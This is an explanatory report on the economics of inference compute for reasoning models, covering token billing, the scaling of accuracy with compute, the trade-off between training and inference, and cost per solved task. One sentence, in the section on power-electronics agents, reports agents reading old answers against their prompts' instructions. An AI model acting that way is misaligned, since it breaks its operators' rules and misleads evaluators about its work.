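# The economics of compute for reasoning models: why firms build data centres for inference, and what that does to competition and AI progress

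## Reasoning models and the compute they use

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. Writing these steps improves results on mathematics, programming and other multi-step work, but it uses extra computing power, or "compute", each time someone asks the model a question. Over the same period, the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data centres, have sharply increased construction. Epoch AI, a research group, projected in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that their capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027.

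One argument for building data centres is that if every task takes more compute, a firm with more capacity can sell more answers, and better ones. This argument combines several claims, and judging it requires some knowledge of how reasoning models produce text and how their sellers charge for it.

### Tokens, visible and hidden

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is often a piece of a word, but it can also be a whole word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates in *Understanding and counting tokens* that a token of English text is about four characters long, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words.

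The token is also the unit of sale. A provider is any firm that sells access to a running model, whether or not it trained the model. Providers usually charge one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends, and another for output tokens, which the model generates. Reasoning models also generate reasoning tokens, which make up the intermediate steps. OpenAI does not show these to the customer but bills them as output tokens.

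Reasoning tokens can add a lot to a customer's bill. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The customer would see 162 output tokens, perhaps 120 words, and pay for about seven times as many. According to the guide, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and customers can raise or lower the number with an "effort" setting. If a request reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer may pay and receive no visible answer.

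Token counts are a reasonable measure of computing work, within limits. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which tests AI models on school examinations, uses them because each generated token corresponds to one pass through the model and one billing unit. Models split text into tokens differently, but in the paper's comparison, token counts for identical inputs differed by less than 9%, while output lengths differed roughly fivefold because of the models' reasoning styles. The measure works best within a single model, since a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than one from a small model.

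### From prompting to training

By 2022 researchers had found that ordinary language models could give better answers when prompted to write out intermediate steps, even with a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step". In 2024 developers began training models to do this. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones, to lengthen and improve the intermediate text. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

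The announcement included two charts that have shaped much of the later discussion. One showed o1's accuracy rising with the compute OpenAI used for training, and the other showed it rising with "test-time compute", the compute used for a single answer. OpenAI also chose to hide the raw reasoning and show a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable scores, and published its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and much of its method. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, which any provider with enough chips can serve. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct final answers and a required layout but did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6%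 to 77.9% and the average response grew longer. The developers had no rule calling for long answers, but responses lengthened because longer ones tended to succeed.

Reasoning then spread quickly, and by 2025 almost every new model supported it, according to Cerebras' *The Economics of AI Reasoning* (2026). Cerebras sells chips for running models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Why a short answer can need thousands of tokens

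In a hypothetical example, a model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens to solve a competition problem, then gives the answer and a brief explanation in 50 tokens. The provider generates about a hundred times as much text as the customer reads.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports DeepSeek's tests of its R1 model on problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, produced 711 output tokens per problem and solved 24.7%. R1's usage rose with difficulty, from fewer than 100 tokens for "1+1" to just under 7,000 on the simpler contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

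Intermediate text helps a language model because the model performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token: about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, plus some work that grows with the length of the text so far. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which makes about 74 billion operations. A 50-token reply therefore requires about 3.7 trillion operations, and 8,793 tokens require about 650 trillion. A model that answers at once has only the computation for its first few tokens to solve the problem. Writing intermediate text gives it more computation, and because each new token can draw on everything already written, the model can correct an error or abandon a failed approach and start again.

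Some models write far more than others to answer the same questions. In *ThermoQA* (2026), a set of thermodynamics questions in three tiers of difficulty, Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 12,000 output tokens per question on the easiest tier and 53,000 on the hardest. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 4 stayed below 3,000, but were about six percentage points less accurate on the hardest tier. Some of the gap in tokens may be due to incomplete counts, because the researchers could count reasoning tokens only where the provider's interface disclosed them.

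### One request in a data centre

Suppose a customer sends a long document and a question about it, 8,000 tokens in all. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the two stages of processing this request.

In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. They store the results in a working memory called the "KV cache", so the system doesn't have to recompute the whole prompt for every word of the answer. The chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs.

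In the second stage, decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. At every step the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the request's cache. Epoch AI put the parameters at 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The speed of decode usually depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. Providers therefore batch many customers' requests together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each customer. Many probably also use a small "draft" model to propose several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass, so the large model doesn't always need a separate pass for each token.

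A model generates all its reasoning tokens in the slow, sequential stage. Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 output tokens per second. At that speed, a 50-token answer takes about a second and a half, while R1's average of 8,793 reasoning tokens would take a little over four minutes. Meanwhile, the request holds a place in the batch and its cache keeps growing. A figure for a data centre's inference capacity, the tokens per second that its chips can serve, therefore means little unless it comes with the model, the length of the requests and the speed that users get.

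### What a firm pays once and what it pays every time

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to create or improve a model. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run it. A developer pays for training once per model and can spread that cost over every later use, but each use adds its own inference cost.

DeepSeek put the cost of turning an existing base model into R1, including the work on R1-Zero, at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of the base model, which was trained earlier in a separate run. Spread over a million requests, the $294,000 comes to 29 cents each, and over a billion, about three-hundredths of a cent. The cost of generating 8,793 tokens does not fall in this way. Batching and better chips can lower it, but generating the same number of reasoning tokens takes about as much computation for the thousandth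 customer as for the first.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) compares the economics of earlier AI models to those of software, which has high development costs but a low marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer). Reasoning models move the business some way from that pattern. According to Ord, if developers pursue further gains by using more compute for each answer, marginal costs become a larger share of total costs.

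The same chips can often handle both training and inference. Google, for example, has used single designs of its TPU AI processors for both. For the eighth generation, it designed two versions, one for each purpose (Quartz, 2026). Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both versions can run various workloads, but specialising makes them more efficient. In a text that the hosting company Atlas Cloud republished as *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek says its machines serve users during the daytime peak and some of them switch to research and training at night.

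Contracts can limit this flexibility even when the hardware allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and some of it runs versions of their models that the cloud companies sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to shift that portion to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of the compute it controls for research and training in 2025 and the other half for inference. Research and training took the larger share in 2024.

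Developers also run models in order to train them. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, each training step took 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each, of up to 32,768 tokens per answer. A single step could therefore generate nearly 17 million tokens, none of them for customers. Ord distinguishes "inference-at-deployment", which serves users, from "inference-during-training", which produces material for improving a model and so may speed up progress. The machines perform the same operation in both cases, but only inference at deployment earns revenue with each request. Inference during training is an investment in a better model, so it belongs with training compute. An estimate of how much "inference" a firm does can mislead if it combines the two.

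### The argument for building more capacity

With these distinctions in place, the case for building data centres to run reasoning models comes down to six premises.

1. More inference compute solves more problems. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against test-time compute is the classic exhibit.
2. The cost per solved task is one that buyers will pay. This cost includes everything spent on attempts and checking, failures among them, divided by the number of tasks solved.
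3. Capacity is scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold.
4. Demand will grow enough to fill new capacity, including whatever extra demand appears as prices fall.
5. Having too little capacity costs a firm more than having too much. Firms must choose before they know the demand: Vahdat writes that Google anticipated rising demand for inference several years before it announced its eighth-generation chips.
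6. Rivals force a firm's hand. Competition bears on the compute behind each answer as well as on the number of buildings, and in *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) the researchers show that providers have an incentive to set test-time compute strategically.

Premises 1 and 2 concern a single task. Premise 2 is harder to satisfy, because an extra thousand tokens can raise accuracy and still cost more than the improvement is worth. Premise 3 describes the present market. Premise 4 is a forecast, and today's shortage is weak support for it if many firms respond at once. Premises 5 and 6 explain why a firm might build even when it doubts the forecast, because it may fear turning customers away more than it fears idle chips, or may expect a competitor to take those customers. Heavy construction alone therefore doesn't prove that builders are confident of demand.

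People disagree about whether these premises imply a more or less concentrated market. Ord suggests that higher marginal costs could weaken the economies of scale that favour a handful of large developers, and perhaps let smaller firms compete. One could also infer the opposite, because if the quality of the answers a firm can sell depends on its computing capacity, the advantage goes to whoever can finance or rent the most chips.

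The other conclusion is that more inference capacity speeds up progress in AI capabilities, both because existing models can use more compute on hard problems and because developers can use the same chips for research and training. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the leading developers have expanded their compute faster than the world's total stock has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it. But once that share is large, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce new compute.

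## How more inference compute solves more problems

The case for new data centres starts from the premise that a model solves more problems when it can use more compute. OpenAI's o1 chart supports this for one model and one mathematics competition. A firm planning years of construction also needs to know which kinds of task respond to extra compute, how quickly the gains shrink, and whether they stop.

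### Four ways to spend compute

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Researchers call this serial or sequential scaling, because each step builds on the ones before it. However, answers take longer to arrive, and a bad early assumption can spoil all the later reasoning.

A model can also make many separate attempts at the same task, which is called parallel scaling. This takes little longer than a single attempt if enough chips are free. A person or an automated checker then has to choose among the attempts. If the task is to write a computer program, the system can run each attempt through a set of tests and keep one that passes.

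Majority voting chooses an answer without a checker by returning the most common final answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and its wrong answers scatter over dozens of values. With enough votes, the right answer wins almost every time. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. A program must also be able to tell when two answers match, so voting suits numbers better than essays.

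Finally, a model can work as an agent, acting and revising in a loop. For example, it can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. A long task can take millions of tokens, partly because the model has to read the record of its earlier work at each step.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain why methods such as majority voting and repeated revision came into wide use only recently. These methods were technically possible with earlier language models, but the accuracy they added often didn't justify the cost of the extra compute. Those models handled long chains of reasoning badly, and their answers were so weak that it made more sense to improve them than to generate more. As models improved, the methods became worth using.

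### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p = 5%, it will probably fail any single attempt. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. With ten attempts, that chance is about 40%, and with twenty it is about 64%.

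If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per solution is c/p. To see why, let N be the average number of attempts needed for a success. The system always makes the first attempt. With probability 1 − p, that attempt fails and the system is back where it started, needing another N attempts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. At p = 5%, the expected cost is that of 20 attempts.

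A limit of 50 attempts per task doesn't change this figure if the system stops at the first success. It would make about 18.5 attempts per task on average and solve 92% of tasks, which is still 20 attempts per solution. Launching all 50 attempts at once is faster but takes more attempts, about 54 per solved task, because the system also runs attempts that it turns out not to need.

All of this depends on a reliable checker. Without one, 50 attempts at p = 5% produce an average of 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it will accept all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. Nearly half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and making more attempts does not improve that proportion. If the checker accepted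 only 1% of wrong answers, about 84% of the accepted answers would be right.

### Why the gains taper

The formula also assumes the model has the same chance of success on every task. Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, so the gains come much more slowly.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 tasks, a 5% chance on each of 30 others, and a 0.1% chance on each of another 20. With one attempt per task, it solves about 27 of the 100. With ten attempts it solves about 62, with a hundred about 82, and with a thousand about 93. If every task had the same 27% chance, ten attempts per task would be enough to solve about 95. The model solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, and after that nearly all the extra compute goes to tasks it is unlikely to solve on any given attempt. If a task requires an idea that the model never produces, no number of attempts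 will help.

A pattern like this can make scores rise with the logarithm of compute, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If that number is ten, going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds ten points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another ten. Each point then needs about 26% more compute than the one before. This looks like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, such as OpenAI's o1 chart, but on an ordinary axis the curve would be steep at first and then almost flat.

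Repeated attempts can produce the straight line exactly when tasks are spread evenly over many levels of difficulty. Suppose a workload has equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Increasing the attempts per task from ten to a hundred solves about one more group's worth of tasks, and so does increasing them from a hundred to a thousand. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a similar relationship from a more general model, in which reasoning is a partly random search through a network of skills learned in training. The line cannot continue for ever, because no score can exceed 100%.

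With logarithmic returns, more compute nearly always helps, so a demanding customer could use almost any amount. But if a company expands its data centre capacity tenfold and uses it all on the same tasks, accuracy may rise by only a few percentage points.

### What happened when researchers raised the budget

The best evidence on where the gains stop comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They gave the models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and ran every task ten times.

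Each run had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the system reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. To avoid waste, the researchers stopped a run once the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

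They then compared the results at these budgets with those at the budgets evaluators usually allow. The last column of this table shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
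| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the researchers raised its budget by just 37%. Relative to that increase, the scores rose nearly as fast as those on FrontierMath, although a rate inferred from such a small step is uncertain. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide large differences between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points on either side. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so one or two of them could shift its result considerably.

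The researchers counted a model's score as having flattened if, at the top of the tested range, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all six models' scores on HealthBench flattened before reaching the usual budget. On TerminalBench, none had flattened at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The researchers also drew on earlier hacking tests, including a set of 71 short challenges on which all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per challenge.

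Extra compute stops helping at different points for different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the model can put the compute to good use, such as by searching, using tools or testing its own work. A coding agent can run its code and learn from failures, while a model answering a medical question without tools gets little new information, however long it continues.

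Many runs also stopped well before using their full token budgets. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept repeating itself. A provider cannot sell millions of extra tokens per task if its model gets stuck after a few hundred thousand.

#### The value of knowing when an answer is right

Models can gain more from resubmitting answers when a checker tells them whether each answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 and 13 points. There was no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

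Even in the runs without feedback, the reported success rates are somewhat higher than a customer who receives one final answer would see. The researchers gave full credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, which suggests that an imperfect checker can still be useful.

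In the same data, splitting a fixed token budget across ten short runs instead of one long run raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, again counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On the other three benchmarks, splitting added three to six percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to its limit. Those tasks take many steps, so a run with a tenth of the tokens may stop before making much progress.

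The result for Humanity's Last Exam also shows how far real tasks depart from the simple formula. If the model had the same 42% chance on every question, ten independent attempts would solve more than 99% of them, but the actual figure was 61%. The shorter runs explain part of the gap, and questions that the models almost never get right probably explain much of the rest.

#### Newer models use larger budgets better

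Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark that the researchers analysed for this comparison, and on most benchmarks they also succeeded more consistently from one run to the next. On four of six benchmarks they needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve, but on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam there was no significant change. In this study, then, better models extended the range of tasks worth spending tokens on more consistently than they reduced the tokens needed per task. This matters for capacity because a large enough drop in tokens per task could, in principle, have reduced the number of chips needed.

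Newer models gained less from making several attempts in parallel. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If this continues, providers will need to support very long runs rather than rely on many short ones. Each long run occupies memory in the data centre for hours.

All of these figures come from one fairly simple agent set-up. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound, because a more elaborate set-up might produce gains where this one produced none.

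### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer that wants better results can train a better model or let an existing model use more compute per answer. If inference could replace training cheaply, a firm with many chips for serving customers could catch up with one that had trained a much larger model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, to find out whether laws that limit training compute would still limit what models can do.

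He took public test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He sorted the models into bands by training compute and their test runs into bands by tokens used. For each combination he averaged the ten best scores, which gave him a curve of score against tokens for each training band. He then found where each curve reached 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

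Those two token counts differ by a factor of 14, whereas the headline figure of 1.4 factors of ten implies a factor of about 25. Both fall within an earlier estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who wrote before the first reasoning models. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, they judged that developers could use about a tenth of the training compute if they used 10 to 100 times more compute for inference. The agreement is reassuring, but the newer figure comes from one score level on one test, and from comparing different models rather than one model trained in two ways. It is also based on tokens rather than operations. A model with less training is often smaller and does less arithmetic per token, in which case the extra computing power needed for inference would be lower than the token counts imply.

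The benefit of extra tokens varies a lot between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model made better use of extra tokens on harder tests, so inference is a poor substitute for training when problems are hard, which is where a customer might want to spend the most. However, each comparison uses only two effort settings per model.

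In every half-year period he examined, scores levelled off as token use grew, and the best results needed both heavy training and heavy inference. Over time, scores rose for the same token use, and on most tests models could use more tokens before their scores peaked. He found no consistent change in how much they gained from each additional token.

Because inference costs recur, replacing training compute with inference compute reduces total compute only for models that are used relatively little. Suppose a developer cuts its training compute by 90% and makes up for it with 25 times as much inference compute. This saves 90% of the original training compute but adds 24 times the original inference compute, so total compute falls only if the original inference compute was less than about 4% of the original training compute. With the 14-fold figure, the threshold is about 7%. A popular model's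 inference compute is well above both thresholds. Heavy inference therefore makes most sense for a small number of difficult tasks, or as an addition to the best available model. A provider with millions of daily users still has good reason to train well.

### Four thousand open problems

OpenAI gave an unusually large demonstration of what inference can do on hard problems in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

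According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems, about 234, as fully solved, and the model had solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean is close to the ideal checker that the repeated-attempt formula requires, because it rejects invalid arguments. Experts have to check results without such a proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

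OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The announcement gives no dollar cost, but Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 per result. That token range overlaps with the budgets in the UK study, where FrontierMath scores were still rising at 10 million tokens.

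The three-hour average covers only the problems on which the model produced a result, and the announcement gives no figure for the roughly 3,600 others. If the model spent three hours on each of those too, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each problem with a result and 51 hours for each full solution. The true figures would be lower if the model gave up early on the problems it could not solve, and higher if it kept working on them for longer.

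The model produced a result for about 9% of the problems. If every problem had the same 9% chance, a second round on the failures would produce about 340 more results. It would almost certainly produce fewer, because the first round has already removed many of the easier problems. OpenAI has not said how many a second round would solve, or how many the model would have solved with one hour each instead of three. The release shows that a few hours of compute can settle some problems that mathematicians had left open, but it does not show how the number solved changes with the amount of compute.

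Two other OpenAI results suggest how widely costs vary. In August 2026 the company announced solutions to ten research problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. A month later its agents resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. They proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

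That proof took far more compute. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found it about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that writing it in Lean took another 17 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. If all had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour may not equal an hour of ChatGPT Pro, and some agents probably ran for less time, but the effort must have been thousands of times greater than for a typical result in the October release. Returns to compute are logarithmic because problems differ this much in difficulty, so a provider can solve hundreds of the easier ones with the compute that one very hard problem takes.

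Outside researchers have started to run trials that make failures public as well as successes. Epoch AI gives each AI system a default budget of $300 per problem on a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In announcing the benchmark, it noted that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem, each with up to a million output tokens, for a separate collection of open problems. A program checks any proposed solution, and a mathematician must confirm it before it counts. Because the number of attempts and the budget are fixed in advance, anyone can calculate how much compute went into the problems that no system solved.

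## The cost of a solved task

Models solve more problems with more compute, but customers will pay for the extra compute only if the solutions are worth more than they cost. Buyers often judge the cost by the published price per token or by the number of tokens a model uses. Either measure can mislead, because a model with cheap tokens may use far more of them, and a model that uses few tokens may fail more often.

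### From token price to cost per solution

The full cost combines these figures with the success rate and the cost of checking:

cost per solved task = (price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate) + checking

Dividing by the success rate accounts for the cost of failed attempts. "Checking" means all the checking needed to obtain one solution, including rejecting failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, call the part in brackets the "cost-of-pass", which is infinite for a task the model never solves.

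Suppose a provider replaces a model with a newer one that costs half as much per token. The new model reasons for four times as long and succeeds more often. Checking each attempt takes $2 worth of a person's time.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Model cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
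| Tokens per solved task | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Model cost per solved task | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Checking per solved task | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| Total cost per solved task | $4.20 | $2.75 |

For a customer who tries 1,000 tasks once each, the provider's bill doubles from $100 to $200, even though the token price has halved. The new model solves 800 tasks instead of 500, so the bill per solved task rises by only a quarter. Including the cost of checking the answers, the new model is about a third cheaper per solved task.

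The "price per token" in the formula is an average of several prices. Providers charge much less for cached input, text they already processed for an earlier request, and much more for output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. One output token therefore cost about as much as 50 cached ones. Most of the output that customers pay for is reasoning. In the tests that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) covers, reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated text.

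The success rate is also an average, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. Suppose a model solves half of a company's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One attempt at each task solves half of them, which works out to two attempts per solution. If the company retries until every task is solved, it needs an average of 1.1 attempts for the easier ones and ten for the harder ones, or about 5.6 per task. A cost per solved task therefore means little unless the number of retries is also given.

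#### Measured costs

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, the mathematics competition on which OpenAI had tested o1. Each correct answer cost 2.5 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 7.7 cents with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5. Terra solved 28 problems in a single pass and Fable solved all 30. Using Fable instead of Terra would have cost $5.78 more for two more correct answers, or $2.89 each, which is over 100 times Terra's average cost per correct answer. With so few problems, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

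Costs also varied widely from one problem to the next. Half of Fable's attempts cost about 10 cents or less, but the most expensive cost $1.99. Moon also ran Sonnet 5 with effort explicitly set to "high" and with the setting omitted, which Anthropic's documentation says is equivalent. The explicit setting cost about a cent (15%) more per attempt, with no detectable difference in accuracy. List prices are a poor guide to such differences. Moon cites earlier research in which ranking models by list price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

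Which model is cheapest also depends on the task. Erol and colleagues found that o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, for each correct two-digit addition. For the 2024 AIME, they let each model hand a problem to a human expert whenever the expert would be cheaper. The average cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small Llama model. A reasoning model can therefore save money on problems that would otherwise need an expert.

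### The cost of failures and bad checks

A failed attempt can cost much more than the tokens it used. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compares models on a hypothetical agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. At July 2026 list prices, an attempt cost $1.20 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 26 cents with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. PitchBook, which sells data to investors, puts the cost of a failure at $17.

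Suppose the customer pays that $17 for every failed attempt. A model with a 90% success rate fails once for every nine successes, which adds $1.89 to each solution. At 65%, it fails seven times for every 13 successes, which adds $9.15. If Mythos succeeded 90% of the time and Gemini 65%, a solution would cost $3.22 with Mythos and $9.56 with Gemini, even though Gemini's tokens are far cheaper. If both succeeded 90% of the time, Gemini would be cheaper. However, PitchBook assumed these success rates. It also assumed that every model uses the same number of tokens per attempt, but in practice the number varies greatly.

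A customer can also underestimate the cost of a solved task by counting wrong answers as correct. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents that build and simulate electrical circuits. In one case, a summary measure showed a few per cent distortion in an electrical signal, but a calculation from the full recording showed about 41%. Counting that circuit as solved would have made the agent look cheaper than it was. Agents also sometimes read old answers even when their prompts told them not to, so the researchers enforced such rules in the software.

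The cost of a solved task also depends on what counts as solved. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write software together with computer-checked proofs that it met its specifications. It counted a project as solved only if the agent proved every specification, since any gap could hide a bug. The best agent solved 27 of 43 projects. Counting each specification separately would give a lower cost per item, but that figure would not help a customer who needs the whole program to work.

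### What happened when GPT-5.5 doubled its price

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the per-token price of GPT-5.4. The price per million tokens rose from $2.50 to $5 for input and from $15 to $30 for output. OpenAI said the new model produced fewer tokens for the same tasks, which would offset part of the increase.

Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, checked this with billing records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers. He selected users whose most-used model was GPT-5.4 (by number of requests) before the launch and GPT-5.5 afterwards. Following the same customers makes it less likely that a change in who used the model distorted the comparison. He compared their requests on 21–23 April with those on 25–28 April, leaving out launch day.

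OpenRouter counts every four ordinary characters as one token, so its count doesn't depend on the model. Summerville grouped requests by prompt length and calculated the average cost per million of these tokens.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median output length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% |
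| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

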